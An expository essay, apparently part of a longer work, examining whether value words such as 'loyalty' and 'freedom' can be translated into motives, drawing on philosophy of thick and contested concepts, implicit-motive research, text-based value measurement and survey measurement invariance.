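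Kindness is also hard to translate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists shovelling a neighbour's snow, adopting a stray cat and standing up to someone's bully as kind acts. Telling the truth can be kind, and so can telling a white lie. A neutral description that covered all of these might be a long list of unrelated acts, which wouldn't help anyone decide whether a new act is kind.

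These examples show that particular descriptions fail, but they don't prove that every description must. Even if every description did fail, the reason might not be that the word is evaluative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Pekka Väyrynen's comparison with the word "pain". There may be no way to say what all animals' pains have in common without using that word, and this could be true even if "pain" isn't evaluative.

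Hare rejected the second premise. He thought an outsider could apply a thick word to new cases by noticing how they resemble old ones. He also thought people can already accept a thick word as a description of an act without condemning the act. In his example, a boy spits in a classmate's face. The classmate hits him and explains why to the teacher, who replies that hitting him was rude. The classmate then grins at the spitter and admits that it was. The grin also fits Putnam's reply, which is that the classmate may think rudeness is bad but sometimes right, when the other person has done something to deserve it.

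Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, shows that description and judgement might be separable even if the outsider fails. She compares three analyses of "tactful":

- A tactful act has a certain neutral quality and is good because of it. Anyone who judges one act good for this quality must judge every other act that has it good too.
- A tactful act has the quality and is good because of it, but whether the quality makes an act good depends on the context in ways that no set of rules could capture.
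- A tactful act is good, and it has some unspecified qualities that make any act with them good. The definition says only what sort of qualities they are, such as ones to do with concern for people's feelings.

The argument works only against the first analysis, in which all tactful acts, and no others, have the neutral quality. Under the other two, an outsider who knew the descriptive part would still not know which acts are tactful.

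The third pattern suits loyalty fairly well. A loyal act would be one that is good because of some unspecified qualities to do with standing by someone. Ruth and her sister could both accept this definition, but Ruth would specify those qualities as telling a friend what she needs to know, and her sister would specify them as staying out of the friend's marriage.

### What this would give a psychologist

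If Hare is right, a psychologist could write a neutral description of the acts that a community calls loyal, and record separately how much each respondent approves of them. Assistants with no interest in loyalty could then use the description to sort acts. If McDowell's defenders are right, the assistants would have to enter into the respondents' outlook to sort the acts, and a checklist would eventually misclassify a new case. On the third analysis, a psychologist could describe the general kind of act but would have to leave the rest to judgement.

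None of these results would include a motive. Ruth, Karim and Joan may call the same acts loyal and approve of them equally, while one acts from affection, one from fear and one from obligation. The motive would be an extra entry in the translation, and it would differ from person to person. Even if McDowell's argument is right, a psychologist can find out that Karim is afraid without deciding which acts are loyal. The argument matters more when the list of motives itself contains thick words. "Devotion", "greed" and "cowardice" all name motives, but replacing "loyalty" with "devotion" only exchanges one thick word for another.

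The judgement in a thick word can also affect the rating directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant even to ask whether someone is chaste. Similarly, a man whose old employer demanded unpaid weekend work in the name of loyalty might rate loyalty 2 out of 7 and still drive all night to help a friend. The low rating would reflect his distrust of the word, but a researcher could mistake it for a lack of attachment.

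### Disputes that definitions do not end

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people can disagree endlessly over the proper use of some words without being confused. He imagined a sport like skittles, with no scores or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters say that theirs does. They all admire the same earlier players, but for different features of their play, and no general rule can decide which team is best.

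Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind. He tested them on religion, art, democracy and social justice, and mentioned liberty only in passing. The table applies the conditions to freedom and loyalty.

| Condition | Freedom | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| It credits a valued achievement | yes | usually, though Keller denies that loyalty as such is valuable |
| The achievement has several parts | being left alone, governing oneself, having the means to act | standing by people, keeping secrets, making sacrifices |
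| People can rank the parts differently | yes | yes |
| New circumstances can change what counts, unpredictably | yes | yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use and defends its own | yes, constantly in politics | sometimes, as when a whistleblower and an employer both claim to be loyal |
| All sides acknowledge a common model | loosely, in past struggles against slavery and tyranny | doubtful outside particular groups, such as a regiment |
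| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop what the model achieved | arguable | little sign of it |

Freedom fits the conditions well, with some doubt about the last two. Loyalty fits the first four reasonably well, but much of the everyday disagreement about it doesn't meet the fifth. For years, neither Ruth nor her sister knew that the other had a different view of loyalty, so they weren't defending their views against each other.

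The last two conditions are Gallie's answer to the objection that "contested" concepts are just ambiguous words. Two people arguing about whether a bank is a good place for a picnic will stop when they find out that one means a riverbank and the other a building. Gallie accepted that a critic could say the same of his bowlers, since one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they only imagine that they are playing the same game. He replied that the teams are rivals if they are all trying to carry on the same model and the rivalry makes them better at it. He admitted that this defence would fail in some cases, and that requiring a single model does not apply directly even to art.

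A researcher can roughly tell ambiguity from real disagreement by seeing whether people still disagree after explaining what they mean. A Colombian who uses *lealtad* partly for general good character and an American who uses "loyalty" mainly for standing by people may then have nothing left to argue about. If so, the word was ambiguous, and separate questions would fix the problem. But if Ruth and her sister still disagree about what a loyal friend does after explaining themselves, using two separate labels would hide their disagreement. Continued argument is only a rough sign, since people also keep arguing out of stubbornness.

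A list of what freedom involves would have to give each part a weight, and people dispute the weights. A psychologist who chose one set would be taking sides. Recording each person's own weights avoids this, but those weights may change. Gallie describes a wavering supporter who sees another team play, understands better what he always admired in the game, and changes sides for a good reason. Gallie still left psychologists questions to answer, such as why different aspects of democracy appeal to different groups. Someone may put being left alone first because she grew up with informers in her building, but that would not settle whether she is right about freedom.

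### When the description changes the motive

The discussion so far has assumed the ordinary view that a motive exists before anyone describes it, and that a person who uses a value word is reporting that motive, correctly or not. On this view, the choice of word doesn't change the motive, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change where a bone is broken.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks some motives are different. His argument starts from what he calls strong evaluation, in which people judge their desires as worthy or unworthy. Someone may badly want revenge, for example, and still think the desire petty. In other choices, such as between two cakes, people often just ask which desire they feel more. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces the term to Taylor's 1976 paper "Responsibility for Self", which he revised in 1985 as "What is Human Agency?".

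To judge their desires in this way, people need words such as "petty", "brave" or "loyal". Taylor argues that when people look for the right word, they are trying to be faithful to a sense of what matters that is still largely unformed. The word they choose makes that sense more definite, and so partly changes it. In one of his examples, a man struggling with overeating stops seeing it as a question of dignity and comes to see it as a question of getting more satisfaction overall. Taylor thinks the struggle then becomes a different experience. He also thinks some descriptions are worse than others, because people can describe themselves in shallow or deluded ways.

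A description can affect something that existed before anyone described it. A patient who learns that his ankle is broken will walk differently, and a person who learns that she is jealous may behave better. Taylor makes the stronger claim that how people understand some motives is part of what those motives are. This is plausible for shame at having betrayed someone, which requires some idea of betrayal. It is much less plausible for hunger, or for Karim's dread of being left out, which a child could feel without a word for it.

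### From duty to love

Martin has visited his late wife's father, Frank, every Sunday for four years. He promised her he would, and he calls it his duty. He stays for an hour, changes the light bulbs and checks the post. When Frank's niece offers to take over, Martin is surprised that he minds. His daughter tells him he obviously loves the old man. He thinks about it for a few days and decides she is right.

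After that he also comes on Wednesdays to watch the snooker. He tells Frank about his trouble at work, something he had never thought of as part of the duty. He is hurt when Frank forgets his birthday. The niece repeats her offer, and he turns it down without feeling that he has to.

On the ready-made view, Martin already loved Frank and had the wrong word for it. His reaction to the niece's first offer supports this, because a man who came only out of duty might have been relieved. Or he may have felt mostly duty at first, and grown fond of Frank after his daughter's remark led him to spend more time there. On Taylor's account, which falls between these, Martin had some unformed attachment, and while he thought of it as duty, he limited it to an hour and a list of jobs. When he came to understand it as love, confiding in Frank and being hurt by him began to make sense as parts of it.

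A diary from the earlier years would help to choose between these explanations. If Martin was already staying late and ringing Frank during the week, the new word probably described motives he already had. If all of that began after his daughter spoke, the word probably did more than describe his motives. But a diary could hardly separate Taylor's account from the second explanation, since both have Martin's behaviour changing after he adopts the word. They differ over whether the new understanding caused the love or is part of it. Martin's memory would also be a poor guide, because people have limited insight into their motives and his present love for Frank may affect how he remembers those Sundays.

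### How complete a translation could be

A value word can be fully translated into a list of motives only if its description can be separated from its judgement, people have settled how they use the word, and their motives exist independently of what they call them. These are fairly demanding assumptions. Even if they hold, each translation would cover only one person's use of the word. No single list for "loyalty" would fit both Ruth and Karim unless it named every possible motive and left open which ones applied.

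If McDowell or Gallie is right about a word, a partial translation is still worth having. Researchers could record that Ruth acts from affection, that by loyalty she means standing by her friends, and that she puts honesty before discretion. This would not settle every new case, so anyone using the translation would sometimes have to ask her or judge as she would. That is probably the best researchers can expect for loyalty. They can still improve their word lists, for instance by asking about friends and employers separately, but better lists would not remove the need for judgement.

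If Taylor is right about someone like Martin, reading an accurate translation can change his motives enough to make it out of date a month later. The risk is greatest when interviewers help people find words for what they care about, as they do when writing values cards, a method that draws on Taylor's work. An interviewer who offered Martin the word "love" might record a motive that the interview had helped to form. The interviewer could get some idea of how much the interview had changed his motives by asking for his own words first and going back some months later to see what he does on Sundays.

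## Do people know the motives behind the values they name?

Psychologists have long suspected that many people don't recognize some of their own motives. Since the 1950s, they have compared what people report about their motives with stories the same people make up about pictures. The two agree so little that either people know little about their own motives or the two methods measure different things.

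The American psychologist David McClelland wanted to show that a need for achievement helps people learn, just as hunger helps a rat learn a maze. *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (Smith, 1992) reports that the need McClelland's group scored from stories had this effect, but a self-reported desire for achievement did not. A 1955 study found that the two measures were uncorrelated. It proposed calling the story measure "n Achievement", for needing to achieve, and the self-report measure "v Achievement", for valuing achievement.

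In 1989 McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger reviewed 35 years of this research and argued that people have two kinds of motive. People report self-attributed motives in questionnaires, while implicit motives, which they are mostly unaware of, show up in their stories. Illinois State University's course notes *Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives* quote the three psychologists' view that implicit motives form "a more primitive motivational system" that comes from emotional experience, while self-attributed motives involve more elaborate thought. Thrash and Elliot (2002) note that both kinds energise and direct behaviour, so both count as motives.

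### Scoring a story

Most of this research covers three motives. People with a strong achievement motive enjoy mastering difficult tasks, those with a strong affiliation motive enjoy close and friendly contact, and those with a strong power motive enjoy having an effect on others. In the usual method, described in *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021), participants look at four to eight pictures, such as a captain talking to a passenger or two women working in a laboratory, and write a short story about each. They write about the people in the pictures because asking them to describe themselves would bring out self-attributed motives instead (Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2015).

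Suppose Teresa, the pharmacy student, writes this story about the laboratory: "Anna's last sample was impure, and she is determined to do better. Maria has stayed late to keep her company. She notices that Anna is holding the flask wrongly and shows her how to do it." A coder would probably count Anna's determination as achievement, Maria's company as affiliation, and Maria's help as power, because nobody asked for it. The more often a theme appears across Teresa's stories, the stronger researchers take the corresponding motive to be.

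The coding rules come from experiments. To find signs of the power motive, for example, one researcher had some people hear charismatic speeches and others hear travel reports, then looked for themes that were more common in the first group's stories.

Stories and surveys can give very different results for the same person. Schwartz counts "helpful" as a benevolence word, but the rule for scoring stories counts unrequested help as a sign of power. Someone who loves giving advice could therefore score high on benevolence in his survey and high on power in the stories. Both scores could be accurate, since a person can care about others and also enjoy influencing them.

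Stories would be less useful for telling Ruth's affection from Karim's fear of exclusion, because both people might score high on affiliation. Some psychologists thought the affiliation score mainly reflected fear of rejection, and one developed a separate score for intimacy. But in a large cross-cultural study the two scores correlated at 0.67, and people who scored high on either reacted to isolation with envy and aggression. Schultheiss and Köllner now doubt that story measures can separate seeking something good from avoiding something bad.

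### What each kind of motive predicts

McClelland and colleagues thought that implicit motives predict what people do spontaneously over long periods because they enjoy it, while self-attributed motives predict immediate choices, especially where other people's expectations are clear. Schultheiss and Köllner describe several studies that fit this division. In each row of the table, neither measure predicted the behaviour in the other's column.

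| Motive | Predicted by stories | Predicted by questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | doing well at arithmetic | volunteering to lead a group |
| Achievement | doing well on an attention task | choosing to continue the task |
| Affiliation | smiling and other nonverbal friendliness | talking about oneself and other verbal friendliness |

The two kinds of motive can also work together. A strong implicit need for achievement might make Teresa work hard, while her conscious wish to become a pharmacist would explain why she works hard at pharmacy. In a 1982 study that Illinois State University describes, researchers predicted students' performance in a course better when they combined the need for achievement with how much students thought the course mattered for their careers. *Implicit and self-attributed motives to achieve* (Brunstein and Maier, 2005) calls the two motives "separate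 but interacting" needs. Schultheiss and Köllner also accept that the division in the table is too coarse to hold everywhere.

The research on rewards and learning treated continuing an activity by choice as a sign of intrinsic motivation. In the second row, however, that choice was associated with what people said about themselves, so observing people's choices does not always avoid the influence of their self-image.

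Other people can also perceive the motives someone reports. For *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, researchers filmed people in a short, casual conversation and asked 30 strangers to judge three of their motives. The strangers' judgements of all three were linked to what the people filmed had reported about themselves.

### How closely the two agree

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, collected results from 56 samples with 6,151 people. Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are, so the researchers corrected for this with the formula

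corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaire).

| Motive | Average before correction | After correction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.110 | 0.139 | 0.080 to 0.198 |
| Affiliation | 0.092 | 0.116 | 0.050 to 0.182 |
| Power | 0.026 | 0.038 | −0.055 to 0.131 |

Across all three motives, the corrected correlation was 0.13, so stories and questionnaires shared 1.7% of their variation. The correlation was lowest for power, possibly because people don't like to admit they want it, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure that power differs from the other motives.

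Agreement was also lower in newer studies, and by about 2000 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers hoped to replace stories with cheaper questionnaires and mainly published studies in which the two agreed. If so, even 0.13 is too high. But after 1989 a correlation near zero supported the leading theory, so later researchers may have had the opposite bias.

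### Are the stories a good measure?

The most common objection is that story scores are unreliable. Trained coders usually agree well, with correlations above 0.75. But when people write stories again, their new scores correlate with the old ones at 0.71 after a day, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. Someone's score on one picture also poorly predicts their score on the next. In a questionnaire, that would suggest the items measured mostly noise.

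Defenders reply that each picture represents a different situation. A woman may want influence at work but not among friends, so her scores should differ between a picture of an office and one of a dinner with friends. In support, Schultheiss and colleagues found that people's patterns of response to individual pictures stayed moderately stable over two weeks, and other researchers found the same over 18 months.

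Unreliability is also unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between the stories and the questionnaires. Suppose the stories had a reliability of only 0.3 and the questionnaires had about 0.75, the average in the meta-analysis. The correlation for achievement would then be 0.110 ÷ √(0.3 × 0.75), or 0.23. This is higher than 0.139, but the two measures would still share only about 5% of their variation.

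Another possibility is that the formats are too different to compare, because people describe their general tendencies in questionnaires but respond to particular scenes in stories. Schultheiss and colleagues therefore wrote a questionnaire about the same pictures, with items that matched the coding rules. People's answers agreed with their answers to an ordinary questionnaire, but not reliably with their stories. An earlier study had found better agreement with stories using a different matched questionnaire, but later studies did not replicate this.

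It is harder to explain why picture stories also disagree with other tests of implicit motives, as Schüler and colleagues found for two such tests. Schultheiss and Köllner, who cite this finding, answer that nobody has validated those two tests by arousing motives experimentally, as researchers did for the stories, and that one of them behaves like a questionnaire. This is a reasonable defence, but the experiments show only that a speech or a party can temporarily change what people write. Lasting differences between people's stories could still have other causes. The term "implicit motive" may also cover several things.

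The low correlations are good evidence that stories and questionnaires measure different things, but weaker evidence that people are wrong about themselves. A man who says friendship matters to him may be correctly reporting a commitment that guides his choices, even if he rarely writes about friends.

### Counting value words in people's writing

Researchers can also look for values in what people write for their own purposes. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* describes how Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues made the English dictionary that Chen and Ye later translated into Chinese. Experts assigned candidate words to Schwartz's types, and the researchers kept the words that tended to occur with others of the same type. They used texts by more than 180,000 people, including novelists, bloggers and Facebook users. A computer counts how often a writer uses words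 of each type, on the assumption that people mention what matters to them. Both "safe" and "dangerous" therefore count towards security.

Only about 2,000 of these people had also rated their own values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues summarise the match as correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 for seven of the ten values, but the correlations for individual values did not reach the top of that range. In essays about people's values and their past week, the seven correlations ran from 0.12 to 0.31. On Facebook, six values matched, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.16.

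The 0.4 appears to come from comparing each person's whole profile of ten values, which gave an average of 0.41 in the essays. Part of this similarity comes from people's profiles resembling one another anyway. Removing what everyone had in common lowered the average to 0.20 in the essays and from 0.33 to 0.10 on Facebook. In another study, people who knew someone well reached 0.66 on the same stricter comparison.

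People's use of words about power, security and conformity did not match their ratings of those values in either set of texts. Their use of benevolence words was more closely related to self-rated conformity than to self-rated benevolence. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people may write about kindness because others approve of it. If Karim posts warm messages about his colleagues, a researcher counting his words could mistake his wish to fit in for care. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, and some overlap is unsurprising because benevolence and conformity are close together on Schwartz's circle.

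In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues collected the essays to see which themes people raise when they aren't given a list of values. They found 16 themes, including faith, family and honesty, but these themes corresponded only weakly to scores on Schwartz's survey. One respondent wrote about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive. Boyd and colleagues thought this person's survey scores showed no particularly strong values, although the score for self-direction was well above the person's own average and the score for power was far below it.

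The themes predicted what people wrote about their past week better than the survey did. This advantage is modest, because the same people wrote both essays, and someone who likes writing about church will probably mention it in both.

### Values in life stories

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) applied the dictionary to stories by students in New Zealand. In one study, 106 students described a positive experience and a great challenge. In another, 152 described the seven memories most central to their lives. The average correlations between word counts and self-ratings of the same values were 0.07 and 0.12.

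Benevolence came first in both the stories and the ratings. Achievement was second in the first set of stories and third in the other, but only fifth and sixth in the students' ratings. This could mean that success matters more to students than they admit. Achievement may also make a better story, since people asked about a great challenge tend to describe overcoming one. The seven memories are better evidence because their instructions didn't mention challenges, but exams and prizes may still be easier to tell stories about than a quiet life with friends.

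The predicted circle did not appear clearly either. In the first study, power and achievement, which Schwartz puts side by side, were nearly at opposite ends of one dimension, and security was close to hedonism. The researchers could still make out a broad contrast between personal and social values. With so few writers, some misplacements may be due to chance. One event can also involve values that usually conflict, as when a student wins a scholarship and uses it to support her family.

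Fischer and colleagues also counted value words in 150 people's stories about ambiguous pictures. The counts had an average correlation of only 0.01 with self-ratings. This resembles the findings on implicit motives but supports them only weakly. A word count would miss Maria's unrequested advice in Teresa's story, because the meaning of that advice depends on who helps whom and whether anyone asked.

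### What people praise and what attracts them

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that people confuse their values with goodness. He uses "values" to mean roughly the things a person yearns for when imagining them, and "goodness" to mean what people tell one another to value, through parents, teachers, religion and films. The two overlap, most obviously in love for others, but they can also conflict. For example, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality may feel ashamed of his attraction without losing it. Wentworth doesn't advise ignoring goodness, because many of its rules help people get what they want in the long run.

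On this account, a survey rating of loyalty could reflect little more than having heard loyalty praised. It would also be fairly clear that Karim values being accepted, not loyalty, if he feels only anxiety when he thinks about standing by his colleagues.

One reader replied that Wentworth was describing desires rather than values. The reader argued that people who ask "What are your values?" ordinarily mean principles, and that someone can adopt a social norm so fully that it becomes their own. Wentworth accepted that values can come from society, as long as the person has come to find the thing itself attractive and isn't just anxious to be liked.

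Part of this dispute is about the word "values". Wentworth could write "desires" throughout and still say that people are often attracted to things they don't praise. But the choice of word matters in the case of a heroin addict, who may yearn for heroin more than anything else and wish that he didn't. Calling heroin his highest value leaves out his own judgement of the craving, and such judgements are central to Taylor's account of motives. Joan is also a problem for Wentworth, because she may keep promises without yearning to.

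Wentworth's test is still a form of self-report, so it may not reveal implicit motives. But some experiments suggest that imagining things helps. Schultheiss and a colleague gave people goals that involved power or affiliation. People's commitment to a goal depended on the motives in their stories when they first pictured themselves pursuing it, but not when they received only verbal instructions. Karim might learn more about his motives by picturing a Friday evening with his colleagues than by rating the word "loyalty".

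### Words as part of the motive

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, holds nearly the opposite view to Wentworth's. He thinks human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and culture, only loosely connected to innate drives such as hunger. A child hears "loyal" alongside "good" and "brave", and adults praise her when she acts loyally, so she comes to feel positively about the concept itself. Later she can decide what to do by asking what a loyal person would do, even when no drive pushes her either way.

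If Millidge is right, the word "loyalty" can be part of what motivates someone, and changing its associations could change what they want. This would help explain why people sometimes change their values after a conversation or a book. It would also explain why they act against values they sincerely hold, since old habits and basic drives can conflict with those values.

Millidge calls his account speculative, but some evidence fits it. Schultheiss and Köllner report an experiment in which words about achievement activated people's self-attributed need to achieve but had no effect on their implicit need to achieve. In the 2019 experiment by Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, describing an act as serving or opposing a value changed how people's values related to their intentions. Concepts therefore seem to matter for deliberate choices, though neither experiment shows that they account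 for most human motivation.

The proposal suits Joan better than Karim. Joan learned early that breaking a promise is wrong, and that belief alone may keep her in her job, without fear or affection. Asking her about loyalty would then reveal much of her motive, provided the interviewer also asked what she means by it. Karim could stop believing in loyalty and still turn up for drinks on Friday, so asking him about it would reveal less of his motive.

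## How does an ambiguous label distort a survey result?

An ambiguous value word can make two groups with the same motives look different, and it can make two groups with opposite motives look the same. Suppose that people who rate loyalty from 1 to 7 are combining two things, how much they care for their friends (F) and how much they defer to their group (G), each also on a scale from 1 to 7. People in group A think loyalty is mostly about friends, and people in group B think it is mostly about the group:

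A's rating = 0.8F + 0.2G

B's rating = 0.2F + 0.8G

| Group | F | G | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.8 + 0.6 | 5.4 |
| B, with the same motives as A | 6 | 3 | 1.2 + 2.4 | 3.6 |
| B, with the opposite motives | 3 | 6 | 0.6 + 4.8 | 5.4 |

A researcher who saw only the ratings would conclude that A values loyalty much more than B in the first comparison and that the groups are alike in the second, and would be wrong about the motives both times.

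The ambiguity also affects correlations. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether loyal people care more for their friends. If F and G vary equally and independently within each group, the loyalty rating correlates with F at 0.97 in A (0.8 ÷ √(0.8² + 0.2²)) but only 0.24 in B.

Trends over time have the same problem. If people in A gradually came to give friends and the group equal weight, their average would fall from 5.4 to 4.5 without any change in their motives.

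### Three levels of measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in the same way in every group. To test this, researchers add an intercept to the one-factor model:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + remainder.

The intercept raises or lowers everyone's answer by the same amount, whatever their standing on the factor. Researchers then check how much of the model is the same across groups. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

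| Level | What has to be the same | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items belong to which factor | the general grouping of the items |
| Metric | the loadings | how the factor relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | the intercepts | the groups' averages on the factor |

If the survey has only one question about loyalty, researchers can't test any of this. Suppose it also has three questions about caring for friends, which both groups understand the same way. If the researchers treat all four questions as signs of one factor, F, then loyalty has a loading of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, provided F and G are unrelated within each group. The configural test could pass, because loyalty belongs to the same factor in both groups, but the metric test should fail.

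The metric test can miss the problem if the two motives rise and fall together. Suppose everyone's G is exactly three points below their F. The rating is then 0.8F + 0.2(F − 3) = F − 0.6 in A, and F − 2.4 in B. The loadings are equal, although the groups understand the word differently. The intercepts are −0.6 and −2.4, so the scalar test would detect the difference.

None of the three tests detects the problem if all the questions share the same ambiguity. Suppose the survey asks about being loyal, faithful and devoted, and A reads all three words as mostly about friends while B reads them as mostly about the group. The factor is then a different mixture in A than in B, but every question relates to it in the same way in both. The data would pass all three tests, and the averages of 5.4 and 3.6 would look fully comparable.

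These tests also compare only the groups the researcher chooses. If half the people in each of two countries read loyalty as A does and half as B does, the countries may look alike, even though two neighbours with the same motives could score 5.4 and 3.6. This is a realistic worry, since Hanel and colleagues found that people's examples of values usually varied more within countries than between them.

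### What the tests found in Europe

In the sixth round of the European Social Survey, in 2012, the item about being loyal to friends had the highest average of the 21 items in the portrait questionnaire. It averaged 5.09 across 29 countries, on a scale from 1 to 6 where high scores mean "very much like me". GESIS, a German social science institute, reports tests of whether the questionnaire worked the same way in all 29 countries.

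One measure of model fit equals 1 for a perfect fit, and a drop of more than 0.01 from one level to the next counts against the stricter level. The measure was 0.892 for the configural model, 0.887 for the metric model and 0.804 for the scalar model. Even the configural model fell slightly short of 0.90, a common minimum for an acceptable fit. Because only the second drop exceeded 0.01, GESIS accepted metric but not scalar invariance, and advised against comparing countries' averages. It also inferred from the equal loadings that the items had the same meaning across countries, but this does not follow if the motives behind an item tend to occur together.

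Earlier studies of the same questionnaire also found problems with comparing averages, so the nearly identical averages for equality in Turkey and other countries are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

The most recent analysis, *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries*, is somewhat more favourable for comparing countries. It covers 374,565 people in 261 samples from 2002 to 2024. When the researchers ignored the survey year, they could compare both the relations between values and the patterns of averages across countries. But results from a particular country in a particular round may not be comparable. Of the 35 countries that took part more than once, only 17 showed metric invariance over time, and the model's fit tended to worsen over the years. In the other 18, an apparent change in values may partly be a change in how people's answers relate to those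 values.

### When neighbouring values overlap

Two whole scales can also measure partly the same thing. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013), in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, report that early tests of the European data could clearly separate only four of Schwartz's ten values: hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security. Some estimated correlations between neighbouring values were above 1. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so these estimates suggested that the model was wrong.

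Saris and colleagues blamed the choice of items. Schwartz had chosen them to cover every part of a value's definition, and some ended up closer to a neighbouring value than to their own. The researchers examined answers to a 40-item version from two samples of German students (395 and 321 people). The item about wanting to be rich was supposed to measure power, but its average correlation with the other power items was only 0.25 in both samples, compared with 0.37 and 0.44 for the achievement items. When the researchers let the item depend on achievement as well, its relation to power almost disappeared. Including it in the power score would have made power and achievement look more closely related than they were.

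The researchers proposed measuring 15 narrower values instead. They split conformity, for example, into meeting other people's expectations and obeying authority. They considered splitting benevolence too, because loyalty to friends and support for people one knows formed a subgroup. But this subgroup correlated with the rest of benevolence at 0.77 and 0.74, so they kept benevolence whole.

Narrower values may also predict behaviour better. In one of the samples, each of ten environmental behaviours and intentions, such as donating money or buying recycled products, correlated more strongly with the importance of preserving nature than with universalism as a whole. But the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.08 higher.

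Schwartz, who helped to write this proposal, has also defended the overlap by arguing that values form a continuum. A continuum is a good reason to expect high correlations, but it doesn't justify interpreting neighbouring scores separately. GESIS estimates the correlation between power and achievement in Germany at 0.98 and counts this in the theory's favour. With a correlation that high, a researcher who found that power predicted people's choice of job but achievement didn't would have little reason to believe that the two values worked differently. The continuum is also a poor defence of the item about being rich, which was closer to the neighbouring value than to its own.

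### Dropping the items that differ

When an item works differently in a new country, researchers often remove it. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, short stories about wrongdoing used to test moral foundations theory, illustrate the drawbacks this can have. *Translation and validation of the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFVs)* (Marques, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) describes a Brazilian Portuguese translation of 90 vignettes, including 16 about disloyalty. The translators adapted some to local life. For example, they changed a girl who was "too ugly to be a varsity cheerleader" to one too ugly to get into a party, after the original researchers objected that "too ugly to be a model" would be a milder insult.

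The researchers then asked 494 university students in São Paulo how wrong each act was and why. They recommended leaving out 22 vignettes in future studies:

- two that half the students did not consider morally wrong
- eight that did not fit any factor
- nine that fitted two factors
- three that fitted a different factor from the one in the United States

Murray and colleagues give the total as 23, probably because the Brazilian article says nine vignettes fitted no factor but lists only eight. Marques and colleagues explain that researchers could not use a vignette to compare the two countries if it belonged to a different factor in each.

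The researchers kept 15 of the 16 loyalty vignettes. For some of these, fewer than half the students thought the act was wrong, but those who did agreed that the problem was disloyalty.

*Validation of the Moral Foundation Vignettes in Latin America* (Jimenez Leal, Carmona and colleagues, 2025) tested a Spanish translation of the vignettes on 618 Colombians and kept only eight of the 16 about loyalty. On average, 57% of participants classified a loyalty vignette as a violation of loyalty, the lowest rate for any moral domain. The loyalty vignettes also had the lowest average wrongness rating, 3.33 out of 5.

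Murray and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, say that participants in Colombia, Peru and Argentina tended to classify loyalty violations as not morally wrong or as violations of something else, such as fairness. The pattern is weaker in this Colombian sample, where most participants recognised the typical violation as disloyal and fewer than half judged any single loyalty vignette "not wrong". But after studying 1,650 participants across all three countries, Jimenez Leal and colleagues concluded that the vignettes are suitable for use within a society but of limited use for comparing societies. People in different countries answered many items differently even when their overall scores were similar.

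Murray and colleagues object that researchers make answers easier to compare by removing the items that reveal cultural differences. They ask, for example, why Americans tend to think it is wrong for first cousins to marry and Brazilians do not. A study that drops a vignette about cousins marrying can't help answer that question.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example drops the loyalty question and keeps the three about caring for friends. Both groups now score 6 if they have the same motives, while A scores 6 and B scores 3 if their motives are opposite. Both results correctly measure caring for friends. But in the second case, the researcher can no longer see from the scores that B uses "loyalty" mostly for deference, or that B defers more than A. If the researcher still called the remaining scale "loyalty", readers would conclude that A is more loyal, and people in B could reasonably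 disagree.

Dropping an item therefore makes sense when researchers want to compare something the remaining items measure well, but it is a mistake when they want to know how two societies understand loyalty. Keeping a faulty item in the total score would not solve the problem either, but researchers can report the answers to it separately. Both teams published how participants classified the vignettes, so readers can still see the differences if they look beyond the shortened sets. Jimenez Leal and colleagues also describe a study in Iran in which researchers responded to a poor fit by proposing to add a moral domain to the theory for that country.

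### How to write a better question

The simplest remedy is to add a gloss, as Schwartz did in his word survey. If a gloss persuaded people in B to give friends a weight of 0.8, the two groups would score the same when their motives were the same. But the researcher would again be unable to see what people in B usually mean by loyalty. The European Social Survey also gives glosses to its translators. In the loyalty portrait, for instance, "devote" is supposed to convey deep concern for people and a readiness to spend time and energy on their welfare. Respondents don't see these notes, so the notes help only if the translator finds words that convey the same thing.

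Asking several questions is more informative if they separate the possible meanings. One question about friends and another about deferring to the group would recover the 6 and the 3 directly, while three near-synonyms for loyalty would not. More questions also let researchers test whether they measure the same value. Saris and colleagues needed more than three items to test a value on its own, but the European questionnaire had only two for most values. GESIS reports that a 57-item successor made comparisons across countries much more successful.

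Portraits can avoid the ambiguous word, but the older ones often contained two ideas. Someone might want to be loyal to friends without wanting to devote themselves to people close to them. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale*, describe a new version for the European Social Survey's twelfth round, in which nearly every portrait is a single sentence. It drops the word "loyal" and has one benevolence item about helping people close to you and another about wanting the people you know to have full confidence in you.

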